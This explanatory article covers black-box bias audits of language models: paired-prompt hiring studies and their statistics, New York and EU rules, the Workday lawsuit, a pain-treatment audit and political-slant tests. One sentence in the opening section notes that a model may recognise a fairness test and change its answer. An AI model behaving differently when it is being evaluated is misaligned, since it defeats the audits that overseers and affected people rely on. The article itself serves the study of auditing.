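# Black-Box Auditing of New and Proprietary Language Models for Bias

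## What is a black-box bias audit, and who asks for one?

A black-box bias audit tests a language model by examining its answers, without access to how the model produced them. The auditor sends the model questions and looks for differences in the answers that depend on who or what a question is about, such as the name on a job application or the political party whose policy a user wants explained. Outsiders usually have no other way to check a commercial model, because most of the companies that build the leading models sell access to the answers without releasing the models themselves.

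A language model is a program that continues a text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve the predictions. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model and examine its internal computations.

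A company that keeps its model's weights private generally gives customers access in two ways. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. A chat interface is the app or website that the public uses. There, the provider puts its own instructions before the user's question and may add tools, such as web search, and a memory of earlier conversations. The same model can be used in both, but it may answer differently in each.

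### How much an auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes several levels of access to a finished model. The weakest is black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. If the company allows the next level, the auditor also sees the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens before software picked one. These can reveal differences that the text doesn't show. Suppose a model that has to say whether to interview a candidate gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 under one name and 0.70 under another. If the software always picks the most likely token, both candidates get a "yes".

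Some auditors get fine-tuning access, which lets them train the model further on their own examples. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect and change the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. White-box access is like also being able to examine every part of the car.

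They also argue that studying the training data or the training procedure can't replace testing the model, because one dataset can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on what the developer does with it. They therefore conclude that an auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access reveals few trade secrets, and the same test works on the next model without a redesign. Testing a model on tens of thousands of applications is also easier than auditing a firm's human recruiters in the same way, which would require assembling them all, handing them a stack of applications and hoping that they decided as they normally do.

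Cen and Alur call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for language models, because the chat product may behave differently from the API, the provider may change the model after the test, and a model may recognise a prompt as a fairness test and change its answer. Cen and Alur do acknowledge that outputs cannot show what a developer intended, which matters because much of US law considers intent when assigning blame. Whether an auditor needs the model's weights to learn more is disputed.

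### Three things that people call bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's outputs tied to a group, person or viewpoint that should not matter to the task. That covers at least three problems, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most concrete kind of bias is unequal decisions about people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models real job postings with invented candidates, and instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. A prompt in that style might read: "Job: administrative assistant, Chicago. Candidate: Lakisha Washington, associate degree, three years as a receptionist. Advance to a phone screen? Answer yes or no." The auditor then sends the same prompt with only the name changed, to Emily Walsh. These are called paired prompts, and over enough pairs, a systematic difference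 in the answers has to come from the name.

Stereotyped text can do harm even when nobody uses it to make a decision about a person. To test for it, an auditor might give the model the prompt "Write a short story about a nurse, a surgeon and a cleaner on a night shift" a few hundred times, then count how often the surgeon is a man and where the cleaner comes from. Any bias would be in the pattern across the stories rather than in a single one, since plenty of surgeons are men. The auditor therefore has to decide what pattern would be acceptable, such as equal shares for each group or the shares in the actual workforce.

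Political or national slant is unequal treatment of viewpoints or countries. An auditor might ask for "a short speech in favour of stricter immigration limits", then for a speech against them, and check whether the model refuses one request or adds many caveats to one of the speeches. To test for national slant, the auditor can ask the same question about the conduct of two governments. Here even the meaning of equal treatment is open to argument, because the evidence on the two sides may not be equally good.

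### Audits, red-teaming and benchmark scores

An audit estimates how large a difference is and how often it occurs. In red-teaming, which AI developers adopted from software security, testers instead try any attack they can think of to make a system fail, and one failure is enough to report.

Gao and colleagues' figures show why it matters whether a result comes from red-teaming or an audit. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively White name on one profile in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. In about 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. Only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. A red-teamer could present one of the 443 as proof that the model discriminates against White applicants, or one of the 953 as proof that it discriminates against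 Black applicants. The audit counts both kinds of pair and calculates the "yes" rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, a gap of +2.12 percentage points.

A benchmark score is closer to an audit, since it also comes from a fixed set of questions. But a developer that reports its own score has chosen the test, run it and decided to publish the result, often as a single number averaged over many groups and tasks. Cen and Alur sort auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors work for it. External auditors are independent, but the organisation hires them. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, academics and journalists, have no contract with the organisation and often get no cooperation from it. A score in a developer's launch documents is internal evidence. It may be accurate, but the reader cannot tell which other tests the developer ran and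 left out.

### Who asks for audits

Regulators and government buyers have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. Their rules differ a good deal, and none of the three below routinely involves an outsider testing a language model with a set of questions.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a black-box bias audit. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars the use of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the minimum for an audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor then calculates each group's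 impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the figures. The law doesn't require the employer to act on them, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The audit must use historical data from real applicants, and may use test data only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. DCWP sets no threshold for significance and no requirements for test data. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, and they may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

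The usual Local Law 144 audit compares different people with one another. A ratio of 0.75 might come from the tool or from differences in experience between the men and women who happened to apply, and an auditor can't tell which from the ratio alone. Cen and Alur point out that when an auditor does need test data, somebody has to be able to query the tool, which is black-box access. They add that different ways of constructing the test applicants can lead to very different results.

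The New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, forecasts more aggressive enforcement from the agency generally.

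The European Union's AI Act reaches much further, but its duties for hiring tools do not apply yet. The Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale and again after any substantial modification, and must monitor the systems in use. Providers do the assessment themselves, except in some cases where an outside body does it. They must also examine training and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination.

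Recruitment tools were due to come under these duties in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The US federal government asks as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the language models that agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply them. It requires every solicitation for a language model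 to request an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints about outputs, and a model, system or data card. Such a card is the developer's own summary, typically of the model's training, the risks the developer identified and the model's benchmark scores.

An agency that wants more may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. Vought gives the example of a test that uses prompt pairs on political topics. Agencies should avoid requiring a vendor to disclose model weights where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

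By default, then, a federal buyer gets the developer's account of its own model. Some agencies require more. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter from May that shares the memorandum's title, attaches a contract clause on bias testing. Contractors must test for demographic and ideological bias, with prompt pairs "where feasible", and re-verify every year that the system complies. They must also give written notice before any material change likely to affect the system's neutrality. The letter mentions independent testing, but the clause makes the contractor responsible for the tests, and the government sees summary results on request.

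Applicants can also sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. Workday was never his prospective employer, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent, a theory set out in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, the court let the case go ahead on a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on a protected group. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

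In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim about proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed, and dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday denies the allegations, and no court has yet found that its tools discriminate.

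The November filings show how hard it is to establish bias from hiring records. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 at all. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the employers' data contain no ages. These are one party's arguments, but a rejection letter shows who lost out and very little about what the software did. Paired applications could test that directly if somebody had permission to submit them.

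### Three questions for any audit

To interpret a claim that a model is or isn't biased, a reader needs to know what the auditor compared. A Local Law 144 ratio compares the men who applied with the women who applied, while a paired prompt compares the same application under two names. Both can be called a "bias audit", and they could give different results for the same tool.

An audit's result also depends on which system the auditor tested. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and that each customer turns them on and configures them, so a result from one employer may not hold at another. With language models, the usual mistake is to test through the API and then draw conclusions about the chat product.

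The date of an audit also matters, because newer models can show different biases. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, but none of the thirteen later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. Someone who cited a 2023 finding of bias towards White names as a fact about language models in 2026 would be wrong about the direction of the gap for those nine.

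## How does a paired-prompt audit measure discrimination?

Paired prompts come from the correspondence experiment, which social scientists have used for about fifty years to detect discrimination by people. A researcher sends employers or landlords written applications from invented people, varies a detail that suggests race or sex, and counts the replies. Written applications avoid two problems that arise when researchers instead send pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Two actors always differ in more than race, and they know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave.

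### Experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. To choose first names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for names much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but not recognised as Black by many people.

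Most ads received four résumés, two with White names and two with Black names, with the names assigned at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the White-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared callbacks within each ad. In 88% of cases the employer treated the two groups equally, usually by calling nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured the White names and 46 favoured the Black names. If names made no difference, those two counts should be about the same.

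Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, generally four pairs per job, with one White name and one Black name in each pair. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants, and the contact rate was on average 2.1 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names.

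They sent enough applications to compare companies too. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide discrimination in both directions, including in a language model.

### Replacing the employer with a model

Gao and colleagues kept most of Kline and colleagues' design and put a language model in the employer's place. They started with 6,007 real entry-level job postings, sampled to match the mix of firms in the earlier experiment. For each posting they invented four candidates, each with an education, a work history, an age and a gender, and made two copies of each candidate that differed only in the name. After exclusions, they had 24,024 pairs across 6,006 postings.

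Each prompt described one candidate, so auditing one model for racial bias took 48,048 prompts. The prompt gave the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's profile, and the model had to reply with a single "yes" or "no". Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero, so that the model always picked the most probable one. For GPT-5.4-mini they also switched off reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. The audit therefore measures immediate yes-or-no decisions about short profiles. A recruiting product that reads full résumés and reasons about them might behave differently.

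A pair can end in four ways: both candidates get a "yes", neither does, only the White-named one does, or only the Black-named one does. Call the last two counts b and c. The number of White-named candidates who advance is b plus the pairs in which both advance. For Black-named candidates, it is c plus those same pairs. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the shared pairs, which leaves

gap = (b − c) / number of pairs.

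For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or the +2.12 percentage points reported earlier. Only the 1,396 split pairs are evidence of which group the model favoured, because a candidate who gets the same answer under both names adds equally to both groups' totals.

The split pairs also show whether chance could explain the gap. If names had no systematic effect, each split pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. An auditor would expect about 698 of the 1,396 to favour the White name, give or take 19 or so. The actual number was 953. McNemar's test expresses that imbalance as a single statistic:

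(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

The "− 1" is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If names had no systematic effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 186 is almost certainly not due to chance.

Statistical significance doesn't measure how much the gap matters. GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to about 91% of all candidates, so the impact ratio for Black names, the measure New York City's law uses, would be about 0.98. US regulators traditionally worry about ratios of 0.80 or lower. But the model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black-named candidate was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

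GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about equal to the average gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues themselves report for human employers. Gao and colleagues say the model's gap is larger, but they give the human gap as 1.6 points. The comparison is loose because the model advanced 91% of candidates, while the employers contacted 24%.

### Clustering and multiple comparisons

The coin-toss calculation assumes that every pair is independent. Gao and colleagues' pairs may not be, because four of them share each posting, and something about the firm or job title might push all four results the same way. At the extreme, if the four pairs always gave the same result, the audit would effectively have 6,006 observations instead of 24,024, and the margin of error would be twice as wide.

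To allow for this, Gao and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs from each posting drawn, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the range was +1.82 to +2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives a nearly identical range, so clustering hardly mattered here, though it matters much more when an audit gets thousands of answers from a handful of cases.

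Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Across fourteen independent tests, the chance of at least one is about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each model's result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0036. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if names had no systematic effect.

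Seven of the nine later models that favoured Black names at the 5% level also meet this stricter threshold. The exceptions are Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041).

### What the fourteen models did

The table shows the race and gender gaps, in percentage points, for six of the models that Gao and colleagues audited. A positive race gap means the model favoured White names, and a positive gender gap means it favoured men.

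| Model and release date | Only White-named "yes" | Only Black-named "yes" | Race gap (95% interval) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
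| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

The gender results look similar to the race results. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen models with 48,048 pairs each. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men. Ten others significantly favoured women, and the remaining two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

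Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence that models from 2024 onwards don't favour White names in this task is strong, since it comes from thirteen models and eight developers. The evidence about earlier models comes from only one, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that a common cause in training may explain both. The correlation calculated from their published gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models but slightly below zero without GPT-3.5-turbo, so this pattern also depends on that model.

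GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396, but the differences went in both directions almost equally often. McNemar's statistic is about 0.6, far below the significance threshold of 3.84. The model may react to particular names in ways that cancel out, much as the companies' preferences for men and women did, or its answers may vary even when the prompt stays the same, which can happen even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues don't report sending identical prompts twice, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

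GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returned "yes" for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and similar profiles. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference. It doesn't necessarily distort the gap within either test, but it is far larger than any gap they report.

### A hiring audit with real applications

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave models the résumé, a transcript of the interview and the job requirements, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

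They first tried the kind of comparison that New York City's law requires, using GPT-3.5's ratings of the actual applicants. The result depended on the rating needed to pass. If only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and any differences might have reflected the applicants' actual qualifications.

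Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns to match, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, because some colleges suggest the race or sex of their graduates.

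To check that the changes worked, the auditors asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions came from weaker models that refused or gave no usable answer. Without such a check, an auditor can't distinguish a model that ignores race from one that didn't infer it from the name.

Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than White applicants, though this varied more between models. Gaebler and colleagues clustered their standard errors by original application because the eight versions of each teacher's file were nearly identical. The pattern held when they repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, with résumés alone, with an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance,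 or with a mostly White West Virginia district in place of the Texas one.

The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the later work included eleven models.

For GPT-3.5, this is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Gaebler and colleagues used a version labelled 0125, while Gao and colleagues list theirs only as GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023. The tasks also differed. Gaebler and colleagues asked for ratings of long teaching applications, while Gao and colleagues asked for one-word verdicts on short profiles for office and service jobs. Either difference could explain the opposite results. The conflict weakens any claim that GPT-3.5, or a whole generation of models, favoured White applicants in general.

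Both teams suspect post-training, the stage when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Gaebler and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and neither team tested it.

### An audit of pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. They described a patient, varied the patient's race and sex, and asked the model to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and decide on treatment. Some prompts stated the identity outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), while others gave only a name, sometimes with pronouns. Young and Matthews compared the model's answers for each of seven identities with its answers for a White man with the same condition.

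In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of responses. A copied number can't show bias, so the audit could have missed bias that was there. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

The main test, in November 2026, covered 17 models in 24 configurations, such as reasoning on or off. It used six cases that Young and Matthews prepared and, for most configurations, another 50 from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and is less strict than Bonferroni.

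When the correction instead covered seven comparisons at a time, one for each identity, six differences remained statistically significant. All six were in prompts that stated race outright, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. The narrower correction makes sense for a hospital considering one particular model, but a claim about language models in general needs the broader one.

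A test can find no significant difference even when the true difference isn't small, so Young and Matthews also checked whether the plausible range for each difference lay entirely within a fixed margin. All the differences in pain ratings were within one point, and 237 of the 238 from the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5.

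The six other cases were much less informative because of clustering. An earlier part of the study had up to 60 pairs for each comparison, but they all came from those six cases, and Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. With only six cases, a test that counts cases instead of responses can't give a p-value below 0.031, so no result would be significant after correction for seven comparisons, however biased the model is.

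Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt, which Gao and colleagues did not. In the main test, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. On the Q-Pain cases with race and sex stated, one model gave the White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another did so in 93%.

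These results apply to short, structured answers. Young and Matthews call their analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance, and they cite a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage that found no name effects after correction.

### What a name signals besides race

An auditor could avoid names by stating a candidate's race directly. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko note in *What's in a Name?* (2024) that models such as GPT-4 often refused to answer such prompts. Stating race may also make a model more careful than it would be with an ordinary résumé. Names are more realistic, but they also convey information other than race.

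Social class is the most obvious example. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the education of mothers who had given their daughters the names in the experiment. Of the mothers who chose the White names, 91.7% had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of those who chose the Black names. This gap of about 31 points was larger than the gap of about 14 points between the mothers of all White and all Black baby girls in the same records. The names therefore exaggerated the class difference between the groups, and an employer might have been reacting to class.

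They tested this by checking whether, within each race and sex, names associated with better-educated mothers got more callbacks. The correlations were negative in all four groups, but none was statistically significant, and each group had only eight or nine names. Kline and colleagues, with far more data, also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex. Both results suggest that employers were responding mainly to race, but neither shows how a language model responds.

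Young and Matthews found that when names were the only clue to identity, one model, Gemma 3 12B, appeared to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than the White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other patients scored 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have seemed to show a bias in favour of every other group. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but it is a good reason to use many names per group and to report results for each name.

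Names can also suggest that someone is foreign. Young and Matthews' Asian patients included Wei Zhang and Hiroshi Tanaka, names that might lead a model to assume the person is an immigrant. Young and Matthews chose their Asian and Hispanic names themselves, without checking how people perceive them. If a hiring audit found a gap for names like Wei Zhang, the auditor couldn't tell whether race or presumed nationality had caused it. Adding candidates called Kevin Zhang or Grace Tanaka would help separate the two.

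If two otherwise identical candidates get different answers because of their names, the model is using something that shouldn't matter to the job, whether it associates the name with race, class or nationality. But without knowing which association caused the gap, it's uncertain who else is affected. A model that reacts to class might treat a Black applicant named Emily Walsh the same as a White applicant with that name, but mark down a White applicant whose name suggests a poor family.

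Names are also only one way race can influence a decision. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted names and pronouns before rating an application would pass a name-swapping test perfectly. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, the differences in pass rates between groups barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

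## How are audits for political and national slant built?

In a hiring audit, the model should ideally give both versions of an application the same answer. A political audit has no such standard, because speeches for and against stricter immigration limits have to differ, and somebody must judge whether the model made an equal effort on both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), in which Claude's developer describes its own test, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it.

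Scoring is also harder, because a short program can count "yes" and "no" answers but somebody has to read a speech. When Anthropic had human graders judge pairs of political answers, they agreed only 85% of the time. Many auditors therefore use a grader model, a language model that scores the answers of the model under audit, though the grader model can make mistakes or have a slant of its own.

Auditors use four main designs, which differ in what they treat as a neutral answer.

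### Questionnaires

The Political Compass is an online quiz for people. Respondents agree or disagree, strongly or mildly, with 62 statements about economic and social issues. Their answers place them on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. An auditor can put the same statements to a model and needs no grader, so this design takes the fewest resources of the four.

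Audits of political slant have produced fairly consistent results. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a test in which 16 leading models took one political questionnaire dozens of times. Fifteen consistently came out on the left, and changing the order or wording of the questions made little difference. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave similar quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

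But a model with a central score on such a quiz is not necessarily neutral. Suppose a quiz has 20 statements and scores a strongly left-wing answer as -2, a mildly left-wing one as -1, a mildly right-wing one as +1 and a strongly right-wing one as +2. A model that gives ten strongly left-wing answers and ten strongly right-wing ones scores zero, as does a model that gives ten mild answers in each direction. The score doesn't show that a user who asks the first model about taxes or abortion will get a partisan answer every time.

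A model that recommends a compromise on every issue isn't neutral, because it takes a side against people who reject the compromise. The zero point on a political quiz depends on which statements the quiz's author chose, and it may not match the political centre of any country.

A Swedish audit used real parties as its reference point instead. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 issues before Sweden's election, using 77 writing tasks such as opinion pieces and social media posts. They classed each of the roughly 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, then compared the results with the parties' positions. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. Views that count as left-wing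 in an American quiz may be centrist in Sweden, but the difference could also come from having the models write texts instead of tick boxes.

The main objection to questionnaires is that few people use a model to answer them. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) points out that a model's answers to a political survey don't necessarily predict how it will summarise a news article or assess a company's risks.

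### Mirrored requests from left and right

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, is closer to the paired prompts of a hiring audit. Memorandum M-26-04 gives federal agencies this kind of test as an example. Each pair requests the same kind of work on the same topic from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task.

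Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, is whether the model helped with both requests in similar depth and with similar engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The other two measures are how often an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses. The table shows the even-handedness scores.

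| Model | Provider's instructions included? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Two models can score similarly on one of the three measures and far apart on another. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, but Llama 4 scored 28 points lower on even-handedness. Refusals were rare for every model, from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

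Anthropic tested Claude against its own definition of even-handedness, which it also trains Claude to meet, and used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. There are still some reasons to take the results seriously. Two rival models scored higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, its even-handedness grades matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time.

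The comparison between companies is weaker because the Claude models ran with the instructions from Anthropic's chat product, which tell Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic found that these instructions can appreciably change the score, so they may partly explain the six-point difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

Llama 4's 66% shows that it often treated the two sides unequally, but not which side did better. Even a perfectly fair comparison would leave this out. The measure could also penalise accuracy, because a model that faithfully reports evidence strongly favouring one side will give the other side a weaker case.

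The scores in the table are dated, and Anthropic has published newer ones for its own models. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

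The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October result. It ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a claim of 99%. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, and 36 out of 36 with any rate above about 90%.

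### One topic in five framings

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that the company designed partly because it considered multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass too narrow. The test has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five questions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral question in the middle. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

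OpenAI assumes that a model should stay objective however slanted the question is. It can match the user's tone, but its facts and its coverage of the issue shouldn't change. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of failure, which OpenAI calls axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
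- refusing a political question without a good reason

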